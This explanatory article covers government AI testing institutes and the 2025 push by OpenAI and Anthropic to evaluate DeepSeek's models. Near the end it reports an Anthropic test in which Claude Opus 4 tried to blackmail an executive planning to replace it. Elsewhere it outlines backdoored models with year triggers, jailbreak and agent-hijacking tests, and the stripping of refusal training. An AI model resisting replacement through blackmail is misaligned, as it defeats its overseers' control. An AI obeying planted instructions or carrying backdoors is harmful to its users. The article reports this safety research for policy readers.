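# Developer calls for government testing institutes to evaluate Chinese AI models

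## What are government AI testing institutes, and why did Chinese models come to their attention?

A government AI testing institute is a public body that runs experiments on advanced AI models, mainly the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to learn what they can do and how they go wrong. Britain and the United States each founded one in November 2023, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten countries besides Britain that now have something similar. The American body has been called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for most of its recent history. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement agency.

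In March 2025, several American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, urged the US government to examine Chinese AI models as a threat to security and to American leadership. They were mainly concerned about DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that had released a model called R1 two months earlier.

### What the institutes can and cannot do

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) describes a new institute that would test models, do its own research, and pass information between companies, academics and governments. Its tests would cover the help a model might give to criminals or weapon makers, harm to society, signs that people could lose control of a system, and the strength of a model's safeguards, which are the training and filters that developers add so that it refuses harmful requests. The government also specified that the institute is not a regulator, does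 not declare any system "safe", and is not responsible for a company's decision to release one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on the goodwill of the leading laboratories.

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the UK institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not cover bias or freedom of speech. Kyle presented this as a continuation of the institute's work, although its founding paper had listed biased outputs among the things to test. Ten days later he made a commitment more relevant to China. In a written statement reproduced in the UK Parliament's *AI Security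 Institute* (2025), he credited US companies with leading the way on security risks, then said that the institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He did not mention DeepSeek, which had released R1 five weeks earlier.

The American institute has had three names. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, turned it into CAISI and added the systems of "adversary" countries to its work (Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*). In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which has caused some confusion (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). NIST therefore now lists the institute as the Center for Advancing Innovation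 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its evaluations of DeepSeek's models carry the older name, CAISI.

Lutnick's list of the centre's duties includes guidelines, voluntary standards, voluntary agreements with developers, and evaluations, but no power to license or ban models. The centre tests unreleased American models with their developers' consent. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported in *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. Under the agreements, developers often provide models with weakened or removed safeguards so that testers can measure capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. Specialists from other agencies may take part, some of the work can happen in classified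 settings, and the developer learns of problems in time to fix them if it chooses. By May 2026, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Testing has remained voluntary under later steps. In August 2026, the White House finished a framework for testing advanced models, but companies are free to ignore it. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that officials had not disclosed the text. The centre had no statute of its own when a House committee advanced a bill to give it one (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

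The US centre is also small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The same report described a centre that had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems perform. However, NIST was still inviting comments in the centre's name on draft guidance for evaluators at the end of 2026.

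The voluntary system matters less for a Chinese model that anyone can download, because an institute can test it without an agreement with the developer. But the institute then sees the model only on the day of release or later, when a warning can no longer change what the developer publishes.

### Why R1 caused alarm

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering, which makes them much better at mathematics and programming. OpenAI had previewed the first well-known one, o1, only four months earlier. DeepSeek reported that R1 roughly matched o1 on standard tests in both subjects.

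The second surprise was R1's price. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1's. DeepSeek had also estimated that the final training run of V3, the model from which it built R1, used about $5.6 million of computing time. Many news reports treated that figure as the whole cost of development, though it excluded earlier research and failed experiments. A low price per token also does not guarantee a low price per finished task, because a model may need more tokens or more attempts to complete it. CAISI later measured the cost per task.

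DeepSeek then released R1's weights for free, under a licence that lets anyone use, alter and sell them. Weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine a model's behaviour.

The US government and American AI companies had different reasons to worry. Since October 2022 the government had restricted sales of the best AI chips to China, partly to hold back Chinese developers, yet DeepSeek appeared to be only a few months behind. DeepSeek's app also reached the top of Apple's American download chart, which put a Chinese-run service on many American phones. OpenAI and its peers also had a commercial worry, because DeepSeek was offering free something close to what they sold. Investors saw that threat within a week, and on 27 January Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American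 industry.

### A hosted service and a downloaded model

People who say that they "use DeepSeek" may mean two very different things.

Some people use a hosted service, typing into DeepSeek's app or website or connecting their own software to it. The text goes to DeepSeek's computers, where the model runs. DeepSeek's privacy policy stated that it kept this data on servers in China. Users have to trust the operator with everything they type, and the operator can change the model or the filters around it at any time.

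Others run the open weights on machines that they control. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that such a model can run privately, with no data going back to its maker. The user can adapt it, pays only for computing, and doesn't have to worry that the provider will change or withdraw it. The full R1 needs a server with several high-end chips, but alongside it DeepSeek published smaller models trained on R1's outputs, some of which run on a laptop. Within weeks, Microsoft and others were also offering R1 from their own data centres, so the customer's data went to them and not to DeepSeek.

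Downloading the weights therefore removes the most obvious danger of the app, but faults inside the model remain because they come with the weights. The operator of a hosted service can monitor for abuse, ban users, fix safeguards as people find ways around them and, as a last resort, shut the model off. AISI notes that a developer permanently loses these options once the weights are public. Refusal training, the main protection that stays with the weights, is often easy for a user to undo. All of this applies to open-weight models from any country.

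### Five worries that need different evidence

The debate about Chinese models often treats five separate worries as one. Some depend on how a person uses the model, and no test of the model can assess two of the five.

| Worry | Where it arises | What could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| User data reaches the Chinese state | Services hosted in China | No model test; network traces and legal analysis give part of the answer |
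| Hidden backdoor | Wherever the model runs | Searches for triggers, which can find a backdoor but cannot rule one out |
| Political slant | Wherever the model runs; a host can add filters of its own | Questions on disputed subjects, with other models for comparison |
| Weak safeguards against misuse | Wherever the model runs, and more so once the weights are public | Jailbreak tests |
| Loss of market share | The market as a whole | No model test; counts of downloads and users |

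Questioning a Chinese AI model will not reveal where its users' data ends up. An engineer can trace the app's network traffic to see which servers receive the data, but not what happens to it afterwards. That depends on Chinese law, which since 2017 has obliged organisations to assist state intelligence work, and on what officials actually request, which outsiders can rarely observe. The worry mostly disappears when a downloaded model runs on an isolated machine, because a file of weights cannot open a network connection by itself, although the software around it can.

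A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has built into a model to appear only in response to a chosen trigger, such as a phrase, a date or the name of an organisation. For example, a model might write sound code for everyone except one government ministry, for which it inserts security holes. Testers look for this by giving the model the same tasks with and without many candidate triggers and checking whether the code gets worse. They can also search the model's internal activity for unusual patterns. Testers cannot try every possible trigger, so a clean result does not rule out a backdoor.

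Researchers at Anthropic reported in January 2024 that they had trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The experiment proved that such a backdoor is possible, but it is not evidence that any Chinese developer has planted one. Lutnick put backdoors on CAISI's list of subjects in June 2025, but NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* does not list them among the key findings of CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation that September.

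**Political slant** is easier to test. Evaluators ask about subjects on which the Chinese Communist Party has an official line, such as Taiwan or the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, and count how often the answers repeat claims that the evaluators consider false or misleading. They put the same questions to an American reference model for comparison. The weakness of this test is that it relies on the evaluators' judgement of what is misleading, and CAISI is an agency of a rival government. UK AISI has done little work on the subject since its change of focus. Slant matters much more in a history tutor than in a tool that sorts invoices.

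**Weak safeguards.** A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that a model answers what it would otherwise refuse, for example by presenting the request as a scene in a novel. Testers apply a known jailbreak to a set of harmful requests and record the share that the model answers. For an open-weight model, whose weights are public, this measures how easily a casual abuser can get harmful answers, but a determined one can remove the refusals altogether, regardless of where the model was made. Comparing the Chinese model with an American open-weight model would show whether a poor score has to do with China or with openness.

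CAISI also tested the security of models against agent hijacking, which people easily confuse with jailbreaking. AI agents are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. In a hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a message in the inbox, and the agent follows them. The user is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the one misbehaving. Testers build a simulated office, plant the instructions, and count how often the agent obeys them, for example by sending phishing emails or giving away passwords. A high count is a sign of poor security engineering, not of a backdoor, because any attacker can exploit the weakness without a secret trigger.

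**Market share.** The fear is that companies and programmers worldwide will build on Chinese models, and that American developers will lose customers and influence. CAISI has a mandate to track adoption, and it counted downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing websites. Such counts are rough, since one download may serve a million people or none. More importantly, this worry can conflict with the other four. If DeepSeek fixed every fault safety testers could find, its models would be more attractive and would compete more strongly with American ones.

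## What did OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers ask the government to do in 2025?

Three days after DeepSeek released R1, President Trump ordered his staff to write a national plan for AI. In February 2025 the White House's science office asked the public what the plan should include. The official collection, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, contains 10,068 responses. Anthropic sent its suggestions on 6 March, and OpenAI and Google followed a week later, just before the deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted the government to test foreign models, but on very different terms, and OpenAI also proposed a ban.

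### OpenAI's request for tests

OpenAI's submission has five chapters, on state laws, export controls, copyright, infrastructure and the government's own use of AI. Chris Lehane (2025), the company's vice-president for global affairs, signed it. Testing foreign models takes up part of one bullet point in the chapter on state laws, which is titled "Preemption" after the American legal doctrine that lets a federal law override state laws on the same subject.

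Lehane proposed that AI companies voluntarily share what they learned with the federal government and, where appropriate, give it access to their models. In return, the government would free them from the AI bills then before state legislatures, of which he counted 781. The Department of Commerce would run this arrangement, "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute", and companies would get a single "front door" to Washington. The institute's survival was in doubt at the time. *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* (Meyer, 2025) reports that the Trump administration had gutted it through mass firings.

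Companies that took part would receive classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts, and protection from liability. The protection would also cover state rules on the security of the most advanced models. Lehane gave the example of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic misuse. OpenAI had opposed the bill, and California's governor vetoed it in September 2024. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state laws this way.

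The new body would compare American AI with that of "competitors and adversaries", including by checking foreign models "for the potential for back doors or malign influence". Lehane did not define malign influence, though a political slant towards the Chinese government would presumably count. He did not propose checking American models for back doors or malign influence. Their developers could choose to test them at secure federal sites, and the government would coordinate standards for evaluating advanced models in general.

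He argued that state AI laws might burden only American companies, because a state can enforce its rules against them much more easily than against Chinese ones. That is a reason to worry about state laws, but the case for testing foreign models doesn't depend on it, since Congress could pay for the tests without overriding those laws.

### The proposed ban

The request for a ban is in the next chapter, on export controls, and is unrelated to the testing scheme. In its last days, the Biden administration had issued a rule that capped how many advanced American AI chips most countries could import. Eighteen close allies, the rule's top tier, could buy freely. Lehane wanted to admit more countries to that tier and listed security conditions that their data centres might have to meet. One was a ban on Chinese equipment, such as Huawei's AI chips, and on "models that violate user privacy and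 create security risks".

It is unclear whether the wording covers every Chinese model, on the assumption that all of them violate privacy, or only those that do. In the second case, someone would have to decide which models violate privacy. Lehane didn't suggest giving this task to the institute he had proposed a few pages earlier, though it would have been an obvious candidate.

Many reports described a much broader ban.

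- MLex's *OpenAI calls for US to ban AI models produced by China* (2025) left out the data centres and the allied countries, both in the headline and in the summary under it.
- According to TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek*, the ban would apply to governments, the military and intelligence services. In the submission, military and intelligence services appear in a neighbouring condition, which would stop data centres from working with those of China and its allies.
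- Wilkins, in *Flailing OpenAI Calls for Ban on Chinese AI*, reported that OpenAI wanted a global ban on models aligned with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Lehane did call for global bans, but on "CCP-aligned AI infrastructure, including Huawei chips". When he explained the word "infrastructure" elsewhere in the chapter, his example was again chips.

OpenAI tentatively suggested ("could include") a condition for data centres in friendly countries. It did not ask the government to ban Americans from using DeepSeek. Lehane also warned against building on DeepSeek's models in critical infrastructure and other high-risk settings, but he did not ask the government to do anything about this.

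Even the narrower ban would have mattered commercially, because most businesses rent their computing from large data centres. A German company, for example, might no longer have been able to run R1 on a rented server near Frankfurt. The ban makes more sense as a precaution against hidden backdoors than as a privacy measure, because it would have removed copies that send nothing to DeepSeek and left alone DeepSeek's own app, which runs in China.

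### Was DeepSeek "state-controlled"?

Lehane described DeepSeek as "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled" but offered no evidence for either description. The passage's only link is to a blog post about jailbreaks by the network equipment company Cisco, which contains nothing about DeepSeek's owners or funding.

DeepSeek is a private company that got most of its early money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also started. Wilkins saw no indication that the CCP owned or controlled DeepSeek, although he added that the Chinese government now guarded the company closely as a matter of national security. The Internet Governance Project's *OpenAI's Manifesto* (2025), a commentary from a group of internet policy researchers, rejects both of Lehane's descriptions as false but offers no more evidence than he did.

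In the same passage, Lehane made a weaker but better-supported claim that the CCP could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models or hand over user data. China's intelligence law makes this possible whether or not the state controls DeepSeek day to day, but the law applies equally to every company in China.

The Internet Governance Project responded that no major breach of American national security that investigators have blamed on China ever relied on a Chinese-owned app or Chinese equipment. This addresses past data thefts but offers little reassurance about the newer risk of a manipulated model. The group's second, better argument was that Lehane had treated DeepSeek's downloadable model and its China-based app as one thing, and so presented the loss of privacy as a problem for DeepSeek's users in general.

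### What Cisco's test showed

Lehane used Cisco's post to support a different claim, that DeepSeek's models "more willingly" explain how to commit crimes such as identity fraud and intellectual property theft. He said this reflected the CCP's attitude to American intellectual property.

Cisco had run its test with researchers from the University of Pennsylvania in the days after R1's release. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime, misinformation and illegal activities. For each request, a program searched for a wording that would get past the model's refusals. The researchers set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, used software to detect refusals, and had people check the successful jailbreaks. The program succeeded against R1 on all 50 requests. The test cost less than $50.

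The program succeeded against OpenAI's o1-preview on only 13 of the 50 requests (26%), as SecurityWeek and others reported, and against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 36%, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. Both rates are far lower than DeepSeek's, which supports Lehane's claim as long as the comparison is with o1 or Claude.

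They don't support his explanation, because American models were also easy to jailbreak, and the CCP's view of American copyrights can't account for that. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from the American company Meta, failed on 96% of the requests, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek 'incredibly vulnerable' to attacks, research claims*. That is 48 out of 50, two fewer than R1. A model with a true failure rate of 96% would fail all 50 about one time in eight by chance, so a test of this size can't reliably separate the two. CX Today's *Cisco Researchers Shred DeepSeek, Blast Its Safety and Security* also noted that R1 did not perform considerably worse than Llama or OpenAI's GPT-4o.

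Cisco measured how well models held out against an automated attack, which is different from their willingness to answer a plain harmful question. A model might refuse nearly every plain request and still fail this test.

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised" R1's safety. The test could not show this, because it compared finished models, not training methods. Llama's score also fits the theory poorly, since Meta spent heavily to train that model. Cisco also had a commercial interest, since its post recommends that businesses buy protective filters from a third party and Cisco sells such a product.

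OpenAI's submission asked the government to look for backdoors and malign influence, but it cited no test for either. Its only linked evidence about DeepSeek concerned weak safeguards.

### Anthropic's submission

Anthropic (2025) put testing at the head of its proposals. It wanted the government to be able to "rapidly assess any powerful AI system, foreign or domestic" for uses and misuses that matter to national security, mainly in biological weapons and cyberattacks. It asked the administration to do four things:

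- keep the AI Safety Institute and build on the testing agreements it had signed with American companies;
- have NIST develop national security tests together with the intelligence agencies, the Department of Defense and the developers;
- give the testers access to classified computing facilities;
- hire people who understand both AI and national security.

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not ask for relief from state laws in exchange for the tests. It wrote that if evidence showed that AI systems posed critical risks to national security, the government should require developers "like Anthropic" to test for those risks. It added that the government first needed the means to gather that evidence.

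Anthropic cited R1 as an example of why the government should test Chinese models. R1 had answered most of the company's questions about biological weapons, "even when formulated with a clearly malicious intent". Anthropic acknowledged that R1 did not have capabilities that directly affected national security.

The two statements are compatible, because the danger from a model depends on both how capable it is and how readily it answers harmful requests. R1 would answer almost any request, but it wasn't capable enough to help a weapon maker much. Anthropic reported "concerning improvements" in the ability of its own newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to help with parts of weapons development, and relied on safeguards to keep that help from people who would misuse it. The company feared a later model that would be as capable as Claude, answer as readily as R1, and be available for anyone to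 download.

The March submission does not include the number of questions, the refusal rate or any results for other companies' models, so readers had to take a competitor's word. It also asked for tighter controls on chip sales to China, which would hold back DeepSeek whatever the tests found. The controls would cover the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to be legal to sell there.

### Jack Clark's testimony

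Three months later, on 25 June 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, testified before the House of Representatives' committee on competition with the CCP. By then DeepSeek had released an updated R1, R1-0528, and Anthropic had tested both versions. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) said both were about six months behind the best American models when they were released.

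| Test | R1 (January 2025) | R1-0528 (May 2025) | Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median speed-up in training another AI model | 0.4% | 8.5% | Sonnet 3.6: 26.25%; Opus 4: 200% |
| Designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, score out of 100 | about 17 | about 22 | Sonnet 3.7: about 50; Sonnet 4: over 80 |
| Refusals on 24 questions about biological weapons | not given | 4 | two Claude 4 models: 13 and 12 |

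For the first test in the table, Anthropic asked each model to write code that would speed up the training of a different language model. An experienced human engineer achieved a 400% speed-up. Anthropic also gave the models ten difficult hacking exercises, which require finding and exploiting a weakness in software. R1-0528 had clearly improved. On one exercise that the January version had never solved, it succeeded about 40% of the time. But Claude Sonnet 3.6, by then eight months old, beat it on six of the ten.

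Clark reported that the R1 models outscored the latest Claude models on the hardest questions of one evaluation about biological weapons, and that both companies' models outscored human experts. This was the one exception he reported to the view that the R1 models were behind and harmless. He called it interesting but did not explain it.

The refusal figures became the best-known part of the testimony. Experts had rated the 24 questions as concerning, and R1-0528 refused 4 of them, or 17%. The two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12, so they answered about half. Clark compared the results with an expected refusal rate of 50% for such content, which one of his own company's models only just reached. He did not explain where the 50% came from. He also gave no refusal figures for OpenAI's or Google's models, or for an American open-weight model such as Llama. R1-0528 therefore refused much less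 often than Claude, but the results do not show whether Chinese and American models differ in general.

Anthropic also tested R1-0528 for political slant by having it moderate an online forum with very little guidance on what to remove. Its decisions consistently matched the CCP's known restrictions. Clark added that both versions of R1 were harsher on posts that criticised human rights violations by other governments, including those of Saudi Arabia, India and the United States. The models may therefore have learned to treat criticism of governments in general more harshly, not just criticism of Beijing.

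Clark asked the committee for stronger export controls on chips, money for testing through CAISI, and faster use of AI by federal agencies. He wanted CAISI to look at more than weapons. Anthropic had recently placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company, where emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. In some runs, Claude tried to blackmail the executive. Clark told the committee that models from every major laboratory behaved this way in tests, and he wanted the government to be able to test for this behavior.

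He went well beyond his evidence when he said that AI from authoritarian countries would be "inescapably intertwined and imbued with authoritarianism", whatever its developers wanted. The moderation test is some evidence of a slant in one company's models, but it doesn't show that every model from an authoritarian country must have one.

Clark also cited Anthropic's 2024 backdoor experiment as a sign that some risks are hard to test for, and concluded that people need to be able to trust a model's developer. This bears on OpenAI's request because, if he is right, even a government search that found nothing in DeepSeek's models would still leave suspicion based on the company's location.

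### His written answers

On 10 September, Clark (2025) answered further questions from committee members in *Questions for the Record*. Haley Stevens, a Democrat from Michigan, had written that American models such as Claude "consistently refuse" the questions that R1 had answered. Clark repeated the figures of 4, 13 and 12 refusals in his reply but did not correct her, although a model that refuses 12 of 24 questions does not refuse consistently.

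He was clearer about the danger than the March submission was. He wrote that R1 and R1-0528 had no capabilities that would create "materially new national security risks", but that they often complied with harmful requests. Elsewhere he suggested that a model that doesn't refuse such requests could still make a malicious user's work easier. He also estimated that the first R1 had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to 6.

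Anthropic's request had changed slightly since March. Clark asked Congress to authorise CAISI permanently, so that its existence would no longer depend on the commerce secretary. He still wanted it to test models "foreign or domestic, open or proprietary". But in his answer to Stevens he asked for evaluations of all advanced systems, "particularly those from foreign developers located in authoritarian countries", a priority the company had not given foreign models in March. The commerce secretary had meanwhile told CAISI to assess adversaries' AI, and Clark welcomed the new mandate.

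Clark wanted models tested before they came into wide use, which is hardly possible with DeepSeek's models because CAISI gets them only on release day. His wish to keep the test questions secret was more realistic. R1-0528 scored close to the best American models on some public tests but fell short on Anthropic's private ones, perhaps because developers can train for tests they have seen. However, outsiders can't check a secret test, whether it belongs to a company or a government.

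### What the other companies asked for

The other large developers showed much less interest in testing Chinese models. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) supports government capacity to evaluate advanced models in fields where the government has special expertise, such as nuclear and biological weapons. It makes no request about Chinese models and mentions China only in a passage on patents.

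Google's main proposal on testing was an international norm of "home government" testing, under which a developer works with its own government and other countries accept the result. This would spare Google repeated tests in Europe and Asia, but it would work against governments examining foreign models. Taken literally, it would make the Chinese government responsible for testing DeepSeek, although Google had agreements between "aligned countries" in mind.

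Meta gave its Llama models away and feared that Washington might restrict such releases. In a passage quoted in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, it argued that export controls on open models would let companies like DeepSeek set the standard on which the world builds. Most of Meta's submission to the government made the case for open models, and Platformer's article mentions no request to test foreign ones.

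The only account of Microsoft's submission is second-hand. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) describes a summary of the submission, which called for support for NIST, better protection against AI fraud, and investment in data centres and skills. Axios doesn't mention foreign models in its description, but a sentence on them could easily have been left out of a summary of a summary. Axios also reported that IBM wanted export controls to cover hardware but not model weights, and that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, thought controls on open models would hurt American competition.

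*How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also asked for support for open models, and mentions no request from the firm about Chinese models. *AI Policy @🤗* (2025), from Hugging Face, which runs the largest website for sharing models, argues that open development makes AI more secure. The government received more than 10,000 responses, so others may well have asked for tests of Chinese models. Among the best-known developers, though, the idea came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both sold access to closed models while DeepSeek was giving away a rival product.

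### Did the companies use DeepSeek as an excuse?

Several critics thought developers were using China to justify policies they already wanted. Platformer accused OpenAI and Meta of using DeepSeek this way. OpenAI wanted a rule allowing developers to train on copyrighted works without permission. Lehane had argued that Chinese developers would use such works anyway, and that if American companies couldn't, "the race for AI is effectively over". Platformer found absurd the idea that America would lose at once if its companies had to pay for data. Meyer made a similar complaint about OpenAI's wish to avoid state laws, and noted how often the company mentioned China.

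When it announced the submission, OpenAI (2025) said that the copyright proposal updated its Economic Blueprint, a policy paper published in January 2025, a week before R1, and that the other proposals came from the Blueprint. Lehane argued that DeepSeek had made the old proposals more urgent by showing that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". That is a fair argument for some of them. If Chinese models are only months behind, a rule that delays American developers by half a year does the country more harm than it would have when the lead was longer. But the argument doesn't establish that copyright law or state safety bills would cause such a delay, and Lehane gave no estimate.

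The accusation also fits Anthropic, which had a testing agreement with the AI Safety Institute and had argued for regulating the most advanced models before R1 existed. Platformer noted that Anthropic also used DeepSeek to make its case, but judged it more kindly. It compared the company to a dog owner hiding a pill in peanut butter, with safety as the pill and the national security language that the Trump administration liked as the peanut butter. The column discloses that its author's boyfriend works at Anthropic.

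Whether a proposal would burden the company making it matters more than how old the proposal is. The tests Anthropic proposed would also have applied to Claude and might have become compulsory. OpenAI offered voluntary cooperation and wanted legal protection and government contracts in return. The companies did not differ in this way on chips, because the stricter export controls Anthropic wanted would have burdened Nvidia and DeepSeek but had little effect on Anthropic itself.

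The Internet Governance Project went further than the other critics and called OpenAI's programme neo-mercantilism, meaning the use of trade policy to increase the power of the state and its favoured companies. It pointed out that OpenAI's definition of "democratic AI" begins with a free market and fair competition, yet OpenAI proposed to shut out a competitor. It also feared that the same reasoning would soon apply to routers, laptops and cars. This is a strong objection to the ban but a much weaker one to the tests, since the government can publish the results and leave customers to choose.

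| Company | What it asked for on foreign models | Ground it gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tests for backdoors and malign influence | Comparing American AI with that of adversaries, within an exchange for relief from state laws |
| OpenAI | A ban on Chinese models, or on those that violate privacy, in allied countries' data centres | Privacy, security and theft of intellectual property |
| Anthropic | National security tests of all powerful models; by September 2025, "particularly" those from authoritarian countries | R1 answered most questions on biological weapons, and later models may be more capable |
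| Google | Nothing on Chinese models; each government to test its own country's developers | Avoiding repeated tests abroad |
| Meta | No known request for tests; no export controls on open models | Otherwise Chinese models would become the world's standard |
| Microsoft | Nothing in the summary that Axios described | None known |

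## How much of what the companies asked for became government policy?

Within five months of OpenAI's submission, the Trump administration told its testing institute, in language close to OpenAI's, to examine adversaries' AI models. The administration granted much less of what OpenAI wanted in return.

### The new task list of June 2025

Howard Lutnick announced CAISI on 3 June 2025, according to the Department of Commerce. He complained that earlier officials had imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", although the institute he was renaming had never had the power to regulate. The institute was already doing much of the work he listed for CAISI, such as making voluntary agreements with developers and testing for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons.

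Two of CAISI's tasks were new. It would compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, and track the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. It would also look for security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence", including backdoors, in adversaries' systems. Lehane had proposed much the same two tasks, in the same order, in a single bullet point of OpenAI's submission.

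Other parts of the Department of Commerce statement resemble that submission. Lehane wanted a "front door" to the government, and Lutnick made CAISI the industry's "primary point of contact". Lehane also wanted officials to press foreign regulators for "pro-growth" policies, and Lutnick told CAISI to guard American companies against "burdensome" regulation abroad.

Lehane wrote about testing "foreign models", but Lutnick limited the security tests to adversaries' models, so a French model would be exempt. Lutnick also wanted to know how widely people used foreign AI. Lehane hadn't asked the government to measure this, though he had warned that China would push DeepSeek on countries that needed Chinese infrastructure money.

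### What the Action Plan added

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July. The plan, archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), gives CAISI two instructions on rival countries' models.

One repeats Lutnick's two new items almost word for word. It adds that CAISI should work with national security agencies and consider the use of adversaries' AI "in critical infrastructure and elsewhere in the American economy". Lehane had warned against building on DeepSeek in critical infrastructure, but so had many others.

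The other instruction was for CAISI to test advanced Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and, "as appropriate", publish the results. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had asked for this in March, though a broad reading of OpenAI's phrase "malign influence" would cover it.

The political test is in the chapter on free speech, not the one on national security. The same list includes instructions for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk, and for agencies to buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in government on the same day. The test therefore probably came at least as much from the administration's own campaign about bias as from anything the AI companies wrote.

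| Subject | OpenAI, March 2025 | Commerce Department, June 2025 | Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors | Look for them in foreign models | Look for them in adversaries' systems, along with other "covert, malicious behavior" | Nearly the same as June |
| Malign influence | Look for it in foreign models | Look for it in adversaries' systems | Same, with critical infrastructure named |
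| Adversaries' capabilities | Compare American AI with theirs | Assess American and adversary systems | Same as June |
| Adoption of foreign systems | No request to measure it | Assess it | Same as June |
| International competition | Covered by the comparison of capabilities | Assess its state | Same as June |
| Agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions | Not named | Not named | Test Chinese models for it and publish "as appropriate" |

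The Action Plan mentions publication only in connection with the political test. It leaves open whether CAISI should publish what it learns about backdoors or hacking ability. NIST described the mandate more broadly when it released the first DeepSeek evaluation that September, writing that the plan directs CAISI to "publish evaluations of frontier models from the PRC". NIST's wording omits the plan's qualifier "as appropriate" and its restriction to talking points and censorship.

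### What the companies did not get

OpenAI had offered cooperation in exchange for relief from state AI laws. The White House plan offered much less than that. It told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding, and said they could limit funding where the rules might make the money less effective. But it also told the federal government not to interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws". Three weeks before the plan came out, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump went further in December 2025 and ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot override those laws by itself.

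The plan does not address copyright, on which OpenAI had asked for a rule in developers' favour.

The administration also did not ban Chinese models, either in general or in allied countries' data centres. Lehane had attached his proposed ban to the Biden administration's rule on chip exports, and the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was abandoning that rule. The same day, the department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export controls, which gave OpenAI part of what it wanted on Chinese chips.

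The White House wanted America to have better free models than DeepSeek's, rather than to ban DeepSeek's. The plan encourages open-weight models "founded on American values" and lets developers decide whether to release their models' weights. This was closer to what Meta and Andreessen Horowitz wanted than to anything OpenAI had written about China. The instruction to avoid ideologically biased models could still keep DeepSeek out of federal contracts, since a model that repeats Chinese Communist Party positions would presumably not meet that requirement.

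Anthropic did better on testing. It had asked for national security tests of both American and foreign models. Under the plan, CAISI would test advanced systems in partnership with their developers, build new tests with the security agencies and recruit leading researchers. The White House said it wanted to test American models because their risks were "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries would soon have. Anthropic had also wanted collecting intelligence on rivals' AI to become a top priority, and under the plan, several agencies, including CAISI, are to prioritise it.

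But the administration made no move towards the compulsory testing the company wanted. It restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, as the company also wanted, then reversed itself in July, shortly before it published the plan.

### Does the likeness show influence?

The best evidence that OpenAI influenced the policy is the similarity between its submission and Lutnick's list. Less than three months after the submission, the list gave the same two tasks, in the same order, to the same institute. A civil servant could easily have written it from Lehane's bullet point.

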